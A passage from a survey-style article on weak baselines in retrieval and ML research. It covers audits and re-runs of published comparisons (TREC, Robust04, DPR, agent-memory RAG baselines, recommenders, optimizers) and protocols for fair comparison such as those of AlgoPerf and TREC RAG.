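In the HippoRAG 2 column, the measured advantage again depends on the baseline. On the smallest collection, the graph system led dense retrieval by 8.1 points but trailed BM25 by 8.5. All three systems used the same chunks and reader, and HippoRAG 2 used the same embedding model as dense retrieval.

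The dense retriever was a modest baseline that used an embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters and passed on five chunks without reranking. Chunks could be up to 1,200 tokens long, about the length of an average document in the archive, so a single vector often had to represent a whole document. The study included neither hybrid search nor a reranker, the combination that beat BM25 by 17 points in Akarsu and colleagues' financial comparison.

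The questions also suited keyword search. Wang and colleagues note that the questions contain precise terms, while the misleading documents resemble the right ones in meaning but give a wrong version, date or decision. Rewording about 150 questions reduced BM25's lead over dense retrieval to 12.1 points in the smallest collection and 10.2 at 3.0 million tokens. The agent's lead over BM25 rose to 9.4 and 7.1 points at the same sizes. BM25 might therefore need a larger collection to overtake the agent when users don't know the exact terms, but the experiment did not include reworded questions at larger sizes.

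The agent could only list folders, search for an exact string and get up to 30 matching file paths, or read the first 8,000 characters of a file. It was limited to 80 model calls per question and reached that limit on 31% of questions in the full archive. A higher limit would probably not have removed the whole deficit, because accuracy also fell on the questions it finished within the limit.

The agents' scores also depended on the harness. With the same model and the raw files of the smallest collection, the researchers' own harness scored 86.3 on a sample of 150 questions, Pi-Agent scored 82.3, and Codex scored 43.9. BM25 scored 82.1, so the choice of harness could determine whether agents beat it. The study tested only Qwen3.6-27B, as both reader and agent, so it doesn't show how a stronger agent would perform on the full archive.

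### The same agent with a better search tool

Wang and colleagues then replaced the agent's file search with BM25 and kept the same model, harness and call limit. They made the agent's first search identical to the one used when BM25 runs alone. After that, the agent could change the query or read more of a document. The scores below are for 150 questions.

| | Smallest collection | Full archive | Tokens per question, full archive |
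|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 81.3 | 54.8 | 5,800 |
| Agent with file search | 87.1 | 36.9 | 895,000 |
| Agent with BM25 | 90.1 | 69.4 | 101,000 |

In the full archive, the agent trailed BM25 by 18 points when it used file search and led it by 15 when it used the other search tool. The file-search result is therefore not evidence that agents in general do worse than BM25 on large collections.

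The agent's weakness was finding documents. With file search, it found at least one relevant document for 39% of the questions in the full archive, compared with 72% for BM25 alone and 78% for the agent with BM25. When it found one, it averaged 85.9, while BM25 averaged 73.8 on the questions where it found one. These averages cover different sets of questions, and the agent may have found documents mainly for easy ones, but nothing in these figures suggests that it used evidence badly.

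Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft also found a large advantage for an agent with a good search tool. In *AgenticRAG*, they gave a reasoning model access to an existing company search system, with tools to search, open documents and find text inside them. On the retrieval benchmark BRIGHT, the agent's recall for the top result was 49.6%, which was 21.8 points above the best embedding model. Moving from a single search to repeated tool use made the largest difference in their ablations. The lead might be smaller against a pipeline that adds query decomposition and a reranker to the embedding model.

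Agents may have a larger advantage on questions that need several documents. At 50 million tokens, BM25 led the file-search agent overall, but the agent scored 56 to BM25's 27 on questions that ask for a complete set of information. In other questions, one search reveals what to look for next. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* leaves these for future work, and they would probably favour agents more.

It is also unclear how much of the 15-point lead comes from the agent's freedom to choose its next step. The agent with BM25 used about 17 times as many tokens per question as BM25 alone. Wang and colleagues did not test BM25 with a fixed decomposition step like Cochran's, or with a token budget close to the agent's.

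## Audits and re-runs of published comparisons

Researchers have audited and re-run published comparisons. In an audit, they read many papers and record the baseline each one used, which can show how common weak baselines are. In a re-run, they repeat a comparison with a stronger baseline or a corrected test. Only a re-run can measure how much of a lead depended on a weak baseline, and only for the comparisons that were repeated. The longest record of both comes from search research, the field that produced BM25.

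### A decade of reported gains in search

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation, gives research groups the same documents and queries and collects human judgements of which documents are relevant. Its test collections stay in use for years, so anyone can compare a new paper's scores with those of the systems that originally took part. In *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, Armstrong and colleagues made this comparison for papers from two leading conferences, SIGIR (1998–2008) and CIKM (2004–2008).

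*Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, 2009), a companion paper, reports that the sample contained 108 papers, 90 of which focused on improving search results. For each, the researchers tabulated the baseline's score and the improved score. Dozens of papers reported improvements, often statistically significant, but scores on the main collections showed no upward trend. Baselines often scored below the median original TREC system, and only a handful of experiments beat the best of those systems.

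Free software often outperformed the published systems. On the TREC 7 collection, the free search program Terrier had a mean average precision of 0.248, higher than all but four of the results published since its release in 2005. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are ranked nearer the top.

The best TREC system is a harsh standard, because the winner of a large contest is partly lucky. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that later researchers had the benefit of hindsight. The comparison with the median system avoids the problem. *Has Adhoc Retrieval Improved Since 1994?* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) tested five public search systems on nine TREC collections and again found no overall improvement.

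In *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) found that the audit's best-known graph combines results for short, medium and long queries, although the best TREC scores usually came from long ones. When they kept only the short queries, most published results on two of the collections beat the best TREC score. Many baselines were still weak, so the finding about baselines is more secure than the claim, which later authors often repeat, that search did not improve for a decade.

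### Gains on weak and strong baselines

An audit can't show whether an improvement over a weak baseline would also appear over a strong one. Armstrong and colleagues tested classic techniques, such as stemming and query expansion, in a single search engine and found that the gains were additive on average but not in every case. Kharazmi and colleagues later ran a larger test with newer techniques.

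They used 71 baselines, each a set of search results that a research group had submitted to TREC between 2009 and 2011. They applied nine versions of diversification to each baseline, reordering the results so that the first page covered several meanings or aspects of a query. They then divided the baselines into weak, medium and strong by score. The table shows the percentage of baselines whose scores changed by a statistically significant amount, for five of the nine versions.

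| Diversification technique | Weak baselines improved | Strong baselines improved | Strong baselines harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IASelect, official subtopics | 94.7 | 30 | 0 |
| xQuAD, official subtopics | 94.7 | 10 | 0 |
| FLA, no subtopics | 42.1 | 0 | 20 |
| IASelect, subtopics from a web directory | 26.3 | 0 | 60 |
| xQuADRel, subtopics from a web directory | 21.0 | 0 | 80 |

The first two rows are unrealistically favourable, because TREC derived the official subtopics from its relevance judgements. Even with those subtopics, the techniques that improved nearly every weak baseline improved only one to three of the ten strong ones. With realistic subtopics, or none, they improved none of the strong baselines and often made them worse.

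The strong baselines also had room for improvement, so a ceiling effect doesn't explain this. Kharazmi and colleagues used the judgements themselves to put each set of results in the best possible order, and the reordered results scored 24% higher on average than the diversified versions. They also found a similar pattern in published data on 30 systems for searching short social-media posts, where a new reranking technique almost always improved weak systems but never significantly improved the strongest.

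Testing a technique on many weak baselines helped only a little in predicting its effect on a strong one. A technique that improved at least three quarters of the weak baselines was unlikely to harm a strong baseline, but there was still no reason to expect an improvement. However, the strong group had only ten members, and a small real gain can miss statistical significance. Akcay and colleagues (2017) later found additive gains from diversification after better parameter tuning, so poor settings may have caused some of the failures.

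Kharazmi and colleagues also checked seven diversification papers from 2010–2012 that used the same TREC data. By their definitions, 44% of the baselines were weak, 56% were medium and none were strong. The papers had therefore tested diversification mainly on baselines where it was most likely to look useful.

### Neural rankers against tuned keyword search

By 2018, many search papers were about neural ranking models. In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, Lin (2018) repeated the test from two recent ones using carefully tuned keyword search. The test used Robust04, a collection of mostly news articles with about 250 queries. Lin combined BM25 with RM3, a form of query expansion that adds words from the first results to the query and searches again.

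| Average precision | Paper 1 | Paper 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest baseline in the paper | 0.2865 | 0.250 |
| Best neural model in the paper | 0.2971 | 0.272 |
| Lin's tuned BM25 | 0.2526 | 0.2528 |
| Lin's tuned BM25 with RM3 | 0.2973 | 0.2991 |

Against the stronger baseline, Paper 1's model lost its lead and Paper 2's fell behind. Paper 1's model stayed slightly ahead on another measure, the share of relevant documents in the first 20, at 0.395 to 0.387.

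In Paper 2, the lack of RM3 mattered more than the lack of tuning. Its plain BM25 scored 0.238 on Robust04, and the neural model led it by 0.034. Lin's tuned BM25 would have cut that lead by 44%, to 0.019, and adding RM3 would have turned it into a deficit of 0.027. However, Paper 2 reported Robust04 mostly for context, and its main experiments used a different collection.

Lin also explains why two baselines with the same name can score differently. BM25 implementations differ in how they split text into words, handle word endings and drop common words, and researchers rarely document these choices. He suspects that tuning effort matters most, because tuning the baseline carefully only makes a researcher's new method look less impressive.

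Two papers can show that weak baselines existed in 2018, but they are too few to show how common those baselines were. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) therefore searched 11 conferences and journals from 2005 to 2018 for every paper with results on Robust04. It found 109 with usable scores, including 18 on neural methods.

- In 36 papers (33%), the baseline scored below the median TREC system.
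- In 65 papers (60%), even the best result was below BM25 with RM3 at its default settings.
- Only six papers beat the best TREC system from 2004.

The highest score in the sample came from a 2009 paper on reciprocal rank fusion, the merging method that many hybrid RAG pipelines now use. Some of the 109 papers were about speed or other goals, so a low score was not always a failure. But untuned free software scored higher than most of them, so it is hard to attribute the weak baselines to the effort of tuning alone.

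Yang and colleagues then tested whether neural ranking added anything to a strong baseline. They trained five neural models to rerank the results of tuned BM25 with RM3, and blended the scores:

final score = α × neural score + (1 − α) × RM3 score

They chose α on separate validation queries. The table shows the results of the test that used the same data splits as Lin's Paper 2.

| Reranker | Average precision | Change |
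|---|---|---|
| None (BM25 with RM3) | 0.3033 | – |
| DRMM | 0.3152 | +0.0119 |
| DUET | 0.3051 | +0.0018 |
| KNRM | 0.3036 | +0.0003 |
| DSSM | 0.3026 | −0.0007 |
| CDSSM | 0.2995 | −0.0038 |

Only DRMM's improvement was statistically significant, even after correction for testing several models. The original DRMM paper reported a gain of 0.024 over a BM25 baseline of 0.255 on the same collection. The gain over the stronger baseline was about half as large, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

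The result for the other four models is narrow because Yang and colleagues used one software library's versions of the models and trained them on judgements for fewer than 250 queries. DRMM relies largely on matching words, whereas most of the others have to learn which different words mean similar things, and that probably takes more data. Search companies could train such models on millions of clicks, but the experiment did not test how well they would then work.

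### The change after BERT

The four failures did not predict how the next generation of neural rankers would perform. In October 2018, Google released BERT, a language model trained on a large amount of ordinary text before any training for search. *Simple Applications of BERT for Ad Hoc Document Retrieval* (2019), which Lin co-wrote, added a BERT reranker to the same kind of tuned baseline, BM25 with RM3, and found a further significant improvement.

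A year after his original article, Lin withdrew its main claim in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), which appeared in the December 2019 issue of the same journal. He had been right about the earlier models, though. The survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) reports that Yates and colleagues repeated the experiment with more of the older neural models and entirely different code, and again found that most could not beat keyword search. The survey says that with BERT "everything changed, nearly overnight."

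Lin was therefore right about weak baselines, but his doubts about neural search proved wrong. A failed re-run is evidence only about the systems it tested, and a better version of the same idea may succeed a few months later. The strong baseline also made BERT's success more convincing, because nobody could attribute the gain to poorly tuned keyword search.

### RAG baselines in agent-memory papers

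Audits of the memory literature also appeared in October 2026. Bao and colleagues, whose RAW-RAG pipeline outscored most memory systems, reviewed the RAG baselines in 14 earlier evaluations. The table lists each evaluation by the name of its memory system or benchmark, grouped by the main weakness Bao and colleagues identified.

| Main weakness of the RAG baseline | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Chunks too large, or too few passages retrieved | Mem0, Memobase, Nemori, RecMem, Memora, BEAM |
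| No reranker | xMemory, LoCoMo, LongMemEval, MemoryAgentBench |
| Units that isolate evidence or bundle it with unrelated text | PREMem, SeCom, SGMem |
| Too little detail to judge | LightMem |

Mem0's developers tried seven chunk sizes, from 128 to 8,192 tokens, but never passed more than two chunks to the model, so their tests couldn't show whether ten would have worked better. Memobase's public configuration passes a single 500-token chunk, and RecMem's baseline passed three to five chunks of about 2,048 tokens each.

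The paper's own experiments support some of these criticisms better than others. RAW-RAG did much worse on MemoryAgentBench with a single passage, so a limit of one or two passages could plausibly explain a large gap. But it did about as well with five passages as with 15. The complaint about BEAM, which retrieved the five most similar pairs of messages, is therefore less convincing, although BEAM is a different benchmark with much longer conversations.

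The four evaluations without a reranker also differ in quality. LongMemEval had already varied the retrieved units, the search keys, the amount of text and the instructions to the reader model. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this and fault it only for lacking a reranker. Because that omission alone counts as a limitation, a list of baselines with limitations can include both thorough and careless ones, so "14 out of 14" would be a misleading summary.

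SGMem is one of the few papers that directly measure how the unit of retrieval changes a RAG baseline's score. On 500 LoCoMo questions, its RAG baseline scored 33.0 when it retrieved ten single messages and 40.8 when it retrieved ten whole sessions. Some of that difference may arise because ten sessions contain far more text than ten messages.

Unlike the Robust04 audit, this one can't rank the systems from their published scores. The Robust04 papers all used the same documents, queries and relevance judgements, whereas memory papers use different readers, prompts, judges and question sets. The published RAG scores on LoCoMo with GPT-4o-mini range from 30.2 to 61.0, but it is impossible to tell how much of that range comes from retrieval. Bao and colleagues therefore describe the weaknesses as their own assessments and say that measuring the effects would take controlled re-runs.

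He and colleagues checked whether memory papers compare their systems with RAG at all. They reviewed the papers behind the systems in their own experiments and five other influential papers. Excluding systems that began as RAG, such as HippoRAG 2, they counted only three papers with RAG results: LightMem, PlugMem and Mem-T.

Their count appears to be slightly too low, because the five additional papers include one by Chhikara and colleagues, apparently the Mem0 paper, which does report RAG scores. The main finding would still hold after the correction, since most of the papers compare their systems mainly with other memory systems. Such comparisons can show which memory design is better, but not whether building a memory was worthwhile.

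The three papers also described their baselines incompletely. PlugMem's baseline retrieved the ten most similar messages. Mem-T's retrieved five chunks of unstated size, and LightMem's paper didn't give the number retrieved. Both reviews criticise LightMem, but He and colleagues took its chunks to be single messages, while Bao and colleagues listed chunk size among the missing details. Anyone re-running LightMem's baseline would have to guess the missing settings.

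Both teams also had a reason to find weak baselines, since each was explaining why its own RAG pipeline did better than earlier papers suggested. The configurations they list are public and easy to check, but calling a setting "too low" is their own judgement.

### Re-running BM25 against dense retrieval

A re-run can supply the number that those audits lack. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) introduced DPR, an early and influential dense retriever, and reported large leads over BM25 on four of five question sets. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2021) re-ran both systems in *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever*. The table shows top-20 accuracy, the percentage of questions for which at least one of the first 20 passages retrieved contains the answer.

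| Question set | BM25, published | BM25, re-run | DPR's lead, published | DPR's lead, re-run | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.1 | 62.9 | 20.3 | 16.6 | 18% |
| WebQuestions | 55.0 | 62.4 | 20.0 | 12.6 | 37% |
| CuratedTREC | 70.9 | 80.7 | 18.2 | 8.1 | 55% |
| TriviaQA | 66.9 | 76.4 | 11.9 | 2.5 | 79% |
| SQuAD | 68.8 | 71.1 | −17.2 | −19.1 | – |

DPR's scores changed by no more than 0.4 points, so nearly all of the change in the gap came from BM25. The correction closed between 18% and 79% of the gap, depending on the questions, and dense retrieval was still clearly better on Natural Questions. An audit that reported only that the BM25 baseline was too weak would have left out both findings.

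The weak baseline also hid the benefit of combining BM25 with DPR. In the original paper, the combination did slightly worse on Natural Questions than DPR alone. With the better BM25 scores, it beat DPR by about 3 points. The stronger baseline therefore reduced DPR's lead over BM25 but made a hybrid of the two more attractive, and many RAG pipelines now use such hybrids.

Sometimes the test needs more correction than the baseline. *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval* (Thakur, Kamalloo et al., 2024) examined a collection on which BM25 had beaten every neural retriever. The collection has 49 queries on controversial subjects, such as whether to ban bottled water, and 382,545 arguments from debate websites. BM25 scored 0.367 on nDCG@10, while the best neural model listed scored 0.342 and most scored below 0.3.

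The collection was unfair to neural models because at least half of the documents they retrieved had no human judgement, and standard scoring treats such documents as irrelevant. But the models also had a real fault, a bias towards very short texts. For a question about privatising social security, a dense retriever ranked first a debate contribution that consisted only of the title "Social Security R.I.B Should be Privatized" and the word "Pass". Irrelevant or unjudged texts of under 20 words made up 51.6% of the top ten results for the dense model TAS-B, compared with 0.8% for BM25.

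Thakur and colleagues removed the very short texts and added the missing judgements. Neural models' scores then rose by as much as 0.52, which showed that the published scores had badly understated their performance, but BM25 still came first. Removing the short texts also meant that the neural models could no longer retrieve them by mistake, so the corrected scores overstate how well these models would do on a real collection that contains similar texts.

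### Recommender systems

In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) tried to reproduce 18 neural methods for recommending items such as films or products, all from leading conferences. They succeeded with seven, using reasonable effort.

They then compared those seven neural methods with simple methods they had tuned, such as one that finds users with similar histories and recommends what those users liked. The simple methods often outperformed six of the seven. The seventh, Mult-VAE, clearly beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

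The researchers tuned the baselines but used the published settings for the neural methods. This is less unfair than running a rival's software with its defaults, since the neural methods' developers had chosen those settings for the same datasets. Further tuning might still have helped some of the methods. The result therefore undermines the published claims of progress, but it doesn't show how good neural methods can be.

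### Optimizers and sparse autoencoders

The same problem appears in AI research outside retrieval. Developers usually train language models with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer, and several papers had reported that newer optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned about ten optimizers, including AdamW, with equal care and trained models of four sizes, from 0.1 billion to 1.2 billion parameters.

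Changing only the learning rate in a commonly used AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast for the smallest model, which matches the largest speedup reported for a new optimizer. Compared with the tuned AdamW, the best new optimizers were about 1.4 times as fast on the smallest model and 1.1 times as fast on the largest. Every optimizer was carefully tuned, so this remaining lead is better evidence of a real advantage than a lead over an untuned recipe. Because AdamW was well tuned at every size, poor tuning does not explain why the lead shrinks as models get larger.

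*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examines sparse autoencoders, a method for studying what happens inside a language model. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, many of which people can recognise as concepts. Researchers hoped these features would help with probing, which means training a small classifier to detect something from that activity, such as whether a statement is true.

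Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding probes based on sparse autoencoders to a set of ordinary probes, such as logistic regression, improved results. They used 113 datasets and included difficult conditions with few examples or wrong labels. For each dataset, they used validation data to pick the best probe from the ordinary set, then from the larger set. The larger set did not consistently give better results, although the sparse autoencoder probes performed best on some datasets.

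This design directly measures what the new probes add to the old ones. Sparse autoencoders also seemed promising at first for other uses, such as detecting faulty datasets, but the researchers then achieved similar results with simpler methods. They don't conclude that sparse autoencoders are useless, and probing is only one of their uses.

### Which comparisons get re-run

The published re-runs are not a random sample of the literature. Lin picked two papers because he thought their baselines were weak, and he says he is not generalising about the field. Thakur and colleagues picked a dataset because neural models did unusually badly on it, although neural models beat BM25 on most other datasets in the same benchmark. Researchers may also be less likely to write up a re-run that confirms the original result, because it is less newsworthy. Leads therefore probably collapsed in a larger share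 of the published re-runs than they would if every published comparison were re-run.

Choosing the largest reported leads for re-runs creates a further bias, even when the original baseline was good. Suppose that 100 papers each report a lead equal to a true advantage of 2 points plus random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The ten largest reported leads will average about 5.5 points. If those ten comparisons are repeated with the same baselines, the leads will average about 2 points, and about 64% of the reported advantage will seem to vanish.

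When researchers replace the baseline and compare it with a score copied from the original paper, as Lin did, some of the change may be due to chance or small differences in set-up. Lin notes that he could not test the differences for statistical significance without the original systems' results. A re-run can guard against these problems by repeating the original systems as well as the improved baseline. Ma and colleagues could attribute the smaller gap to BM25 because DPR's scores hardly changed. Cochran went further, running both RAG pipelines on the same questions and comparing them with the same wiki answers.

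Selecting papers by a fixed rule also helps. Yang and colleagues searched for every Robust04 paper in their chosen venues, so their 33% is a much better estimate of how often baselines were weak than Lin's two examples. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues also used a rule, but they could reproduce only seven of the 18 methods, and the direction of the resulting bias is unclear. Researchers who share working code may be more careful than average, in which case the other 11 methods could have done even worse, but some of those 11 may have been good methods with poor documentation.

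The search studies are not independent of one another either. Lin co-wrote the re-runs by Yang, Ma and Thakur and their colleagues, and his group, which is known for strong keyword baselines, may be especially good at making keyword search work. But the group also published one of the early BERT results that overturned Lin's position, using the same baseline he had used to argue for it.

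## Protocols for a fair comparison

Researchers could have prevented many of the faults in those audits and re-runs by setting the rules of each comparison beforehand. Each rule prevents only one kind of error, so a comparison needs several. Several examples below come from AlgoPerf, a benchmark of the optimizers that train neural networks, whose organisers have measured how much the rules affect the results.

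### The same reader, documents and judge

If both systems use the same reader, documents and judge, a researcher can't mistake the benefit of a better language model for the benefit of a new design. But shared conditions may suit one side better. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) compares two optimizers on an image classifier. The error rate was 3.8% with Nesterov momentum and 4.1% with AdamW. After a small change to the classifier, Nesterov's error rose to 7.3% and AdamW's to 4.2%. Raising Nesterov's learning rate gradually at the start of training brought its error back to 3.8%.

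A shared prompt can make a RAG comparison unfair, since a prompt written for short passages may work badly with wiki pages. Letting each side tune its own prompt is fairer. A shared judge that gives longer answers higher scores also favours whichever system writes more, so the rules should set the same answer length for both systems.

### Tuning budgets, search spaces and goals

Giving the retrieval baseline and the competing architecture the same number of tuning trials removes the false advantage that comes from comparing the best of 20 configurations with a single one. The trials should use development questions that are separate from the test questions. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) measured the effect of tuning every model on the test data instead. Accuracy rose by a similar amount for nearly all models, and their rankings barely changed. For 35 of 40 combinations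 of model and benchmark, the increase was smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs. Tuning only one side on the test questions is a greater danger to the measured gap.

Giving each system the same number of tuning tries can still be unfair if the search spaces differ. Dahl and colleagues gave AdamW 20 tries in each of two search spaces, one inside the other. Both looked reasonable beforehand, but the narrower one gave better results on all eight tasks. On one image task, the error rate was 23.3% with the narrower space and 24.3% with the broader one. A researcher could accidentally weaken a baseline this way, so a paper should report the range searched for every setting as well as the number of tries.

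Both systems also need to be tuned for the same goal. Dahl and colleagues trained a classifier twice with the same AdamW settings but different planned training lengths. The run that was 20% shorter reached a median error of 22.7%, against 22.6% for the longer one. If one team tunes for accuracy and another for speed, the second can report a speedup without a better algorithm. Similarly, a RAG pipeline tuned only for accuracy may retrieve more text than it needs, which makes it look inefficient next to a system tuned for efficiency.

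### Matched budgets and curves

Matching the amount of text or computation keeps researchers from mistaking the effect of extra passages for an advantage of the design. Extra passages explained almost the whole gap between plain RAG and local graph search on MultiHop-RAG. But matching one resource can leave another unequal. For example, Cochran's decomposition pipeline used fewer tokens than the wiki but took longer.

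A system's actual usage may also differ from its stated limit. The prediction software Orcetra overran its 60-second limit because it checked the limit only before continuing its search loop, while the two systems compared with it used the limit as a hard stop. Zhang and Zhao point out that reporting the time used alongside the limit is enough to reveal the discrepancy.

Reporting scores at several budgets makes it harder to pick the one budget that favours a new system. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) found that the optimizer DiLoCo had the highest expected score with up to five tuning tries, but NAdamW and Muon overtook it with more. When the ranking changes with the budget like this, there is no overall winner, and readers have to know which budget is closest to their own.

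### Finding the source of a lead

A comparison should include at least one baseline that shares the suspected source of the new system's advantage. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from its own field. A method designed for safety is expected to cause fewer safety violations than a standard method with no safety constraints, so a stronger test would compare it with other constrained methods. Cochran's decomposition pipeline was a baseline of this kind. Such a baseline tests only the source of advantage the researcher suspected, and it may also introduce other differences, as decomposition did by bringing in more passages.

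Ablations can narrow down the source of a measured advantage by changing the baseline into the competing system one step at a time. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues did this for two AlgoPerf entries that used Muon, one written in JAX and the other in PyTorch. The PyTorch entry also divided Muon's matrix calculations among the GPUs instead of repeating them on each, and used different settings.

| Framework | Matrix calculations | Settings | Score |
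|---|---|---|---|
| JAX | Repeated | JAX entry's | 0.285 |
| PyTorch | Repeated | JAX entry's | 0.297 |
| PyTorch | Divided | JAX entry's | 0.314 |
| PyTorch | Divided | PyTorch entry's | 0.423 |
| PyTorch | Repeated | PyTorch entry's | 0.383 |

The entries used the same optimizer but differed by 0.139, mostly because of their settings. The exact share due to settings depends on the order in which the changes are made. Dividing the calculations added 0.017 with the JAX entry's settings and 0.040 with the PyTorch entry's. An ablation in only one order would not have shown this, so it is better to test all combinations of the main changes when there are few enough.

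### Uncertainty and thresholds

Because both systems answer the same questions, researchers can compare them question by question. Suppose that out of 100 questions both systems answer 60 correctly, only the new system answers another 14, and only the baseline answers another 4. The scores are 74% and 64%, and the standard error of the 10-point gap is

√[(14 + 4) − (14 − 4)²/100] / 100 = 0.041, or 4.1 points.

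The 95% interval runs from about 2 to 18 points. Treating the scores as coming from two separate sets of questions would raise the standard error to 6.5 points, and the interval would include zero. The paired calculation is more precise because it removes the variation in question difficulty that affects both systems.

A confidence interval doesn't cover every source of error. *Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes* reports intervals over its 59 questions that exclude zero for every gap except one. But each system ran only once, so the intervals don't include how much the answers or the judge's scores would vary in a second run. Confidence intervals also don't correct for a biased test. Orcetra's apparent advantage was highly statistically significant before Zhang and Zhao corrected the faults that had favoured it.

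Registering a threshold in advance stops researchers from choosing the rule that gives the result they want. In Cochran's study, GPT-5.4's scores alone would have met the threshold for organisation, but the registered rule used the average of both judges' scores, which fell short. Registration can't make a weak baseline stronger, though. Only Cochran's unregistered decomposition run showed how much the wiki's lead depended on the baseline.

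### Who configures each system, and what it costs

If each system's own developers configure it, they can't later object that a rival misconfigured it, as Zep did about Mem0's tests. Developers also have an interest in reporting their best run, so someone else should run the frozen configurations. AlgoPerf works this way. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, the organisers computed all the results themselves on identical hardware. This protocol doesn't control for differences in the teams' skill or in the time they spend.

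Reporting cost beside quality lets readers decide whether a system's advantage is worth paying for, provided the costs are recorded in enough detail. Cochran recommends recording four token counts for every model call: new input, text written to a cache, text read from a cache, and output. Providers charge different prices for these. His own record of building the wiki combined the first three, and even after recovering the separate counts, he could only estimate the price-weighted total as a range. Token counts also leave out the labour of installing and maintaining a system.

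### TREC's shared tasks

The search audits relied on test collections from TREC, a conference run by the US standards agency NIST. TREC usually chooses which documents to judge by pooling, which NIST's glossary, *TREC Lingo*, defines as taking the top n documents from each submission. People then label the pooled documents for relevance. These labels don't exist until the participating groups have submitted their results, so nobody can tune on them.

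The 2025 RAG track used 105 queries, each a few sentences long, and received more than 150 submissions. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) explain in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* that answers could have at most 400 words and that each sentence had to cite the passages that supported it. Assessors graded passages from 0 to 4 by how many parts of the query they covered. The evaluation also measured how many important facts an answer included and whether its citations supported it.

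The track separated retrieval from writing. In one task, all participants wrote answers from the same ranked passages, while in another they could use their own retrieval. A group that enters the same writing model in both can therefore estimate what its own retrieval adds.

The organisers' shared passages were a strong baseline. Their pipeline merged 1,000 results from a learned keyword method with 1,000 from an embedding model, then applied two rerankers and kept the top 100. TREC RAG's *TREC 2025 RAG Baselines and validator script* also offered complete pipelines that retrieve, rerank and write. Any participant could use these, so nobody had to rely on a weak retriever.

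TREC does not equalise tuning effort or computation in the complete RAG task. NIST publishes a description of each submission, which helps readers see these differences. One 2025 entry, for example, merged the results of four searches and had GPT-4.1-mini rerank them in three passes.

Pooling can also leave documents unjudged. In the multilingual task covered by the *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), assessors had judged about 98% of the top 20 documents for most of the listed submissions, but only 37.5% for two of them. Both of those submissions scored 0.164 on nDCG@20, compared with a best score of 0.661. Their scores may therefore be too low, as the neural retrievers' scores were on the Touché collection. A system built after the judging has the same disadvantage.

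According to TREC RAG, the 2024 RAG track reduced this problem by adding to the pool every passage that an answer cited. Language models could fill more of the gaps if their judgements were reliable enough. TREC Auto-Judge, a 2026 track, is testing their reliability by asking participants to score all the systems in a track automatically and comparing the results with manual labels.

### AlgoPerf's fixed tuning budgets

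AlgoPerf measures how quickly an optimizer can train a neural network to a set level of quality. Submitters can change the optimizer but not the network or the data. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, describe the rules of the first competition, which had eight training tasks and two ways to enter:

- **External tuning:** the submitter supplies one search space for all tasks, or a list of five configurations. For each task, the organisers try five configurations and keep the fastest. They repeat this five times with different random seeds and take the median.
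- **Self-tuning:** the submitter supplies a single procedure for all tasks. Any tuning happens during training and counts towards the time, but the time limit is three times as long.

The score reflects how close an entry comes to the fastest time on each task, and an entry that is fastest on every task scores 1. An entry that misses the target on a task gets no credit for that task.

These rules make the search space part of the algorithm, so a submitter can't search widely in private and then publish only the winning settings for each task. They also produced strong baselines. Five external-tuning entries beat their baseline, but only one self-tuning entry did. MLCommons, which runs the competition, awarded $25,000 for external tuning but withheld the self-tuning prize, partly because the baselines were hard to beat. The external-tuning winner trained networks about 28% faster than its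 baseline, and the self-tuning winner about 8% faster.

The latest results, from autumn 2026, cover 13 self-tuning entries. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues added a ninth task, training a language model, moved to newer hardware, and halved the self-tuning allowance to 1.5 times the external limit. The table shows six entries' scores under the normal targets and under targets 10% easier.

| Entry | Score | Rank | Score, easier targets | Rank, easier targets |
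|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2, PyTorch | 0.568 | 1 | 0.607 | 3 |
| AdEMAMix, effectively AdamW, PyTorch | 0.519 | 2 | 0.521 | 7 |
| NAdamW, the earlier baseline, JAX | 0.451 | 4 | 0.493 | 8 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2, JAX | 0.441 | 5 | 0.685 | 1 |
| Muon, PyTorch | 0.423 | 6 | 0.599 | 4 |
| AdEMAMix as designed, PyTorch | 0.246 | 12 | 0.625 | 2 |

The runner-up was submitted as AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving average to AdamW, but it was essentially well-tuned AdamW. It phased in the average over 500,000 training steps, while the tasks were planned to last at most about 113,000, so the average never had much effect. Another entry that used AdEMAMix as designed came 12th. The second-place result would have looked like evidence for AdEMAMix to anyone who didn't check the settings.

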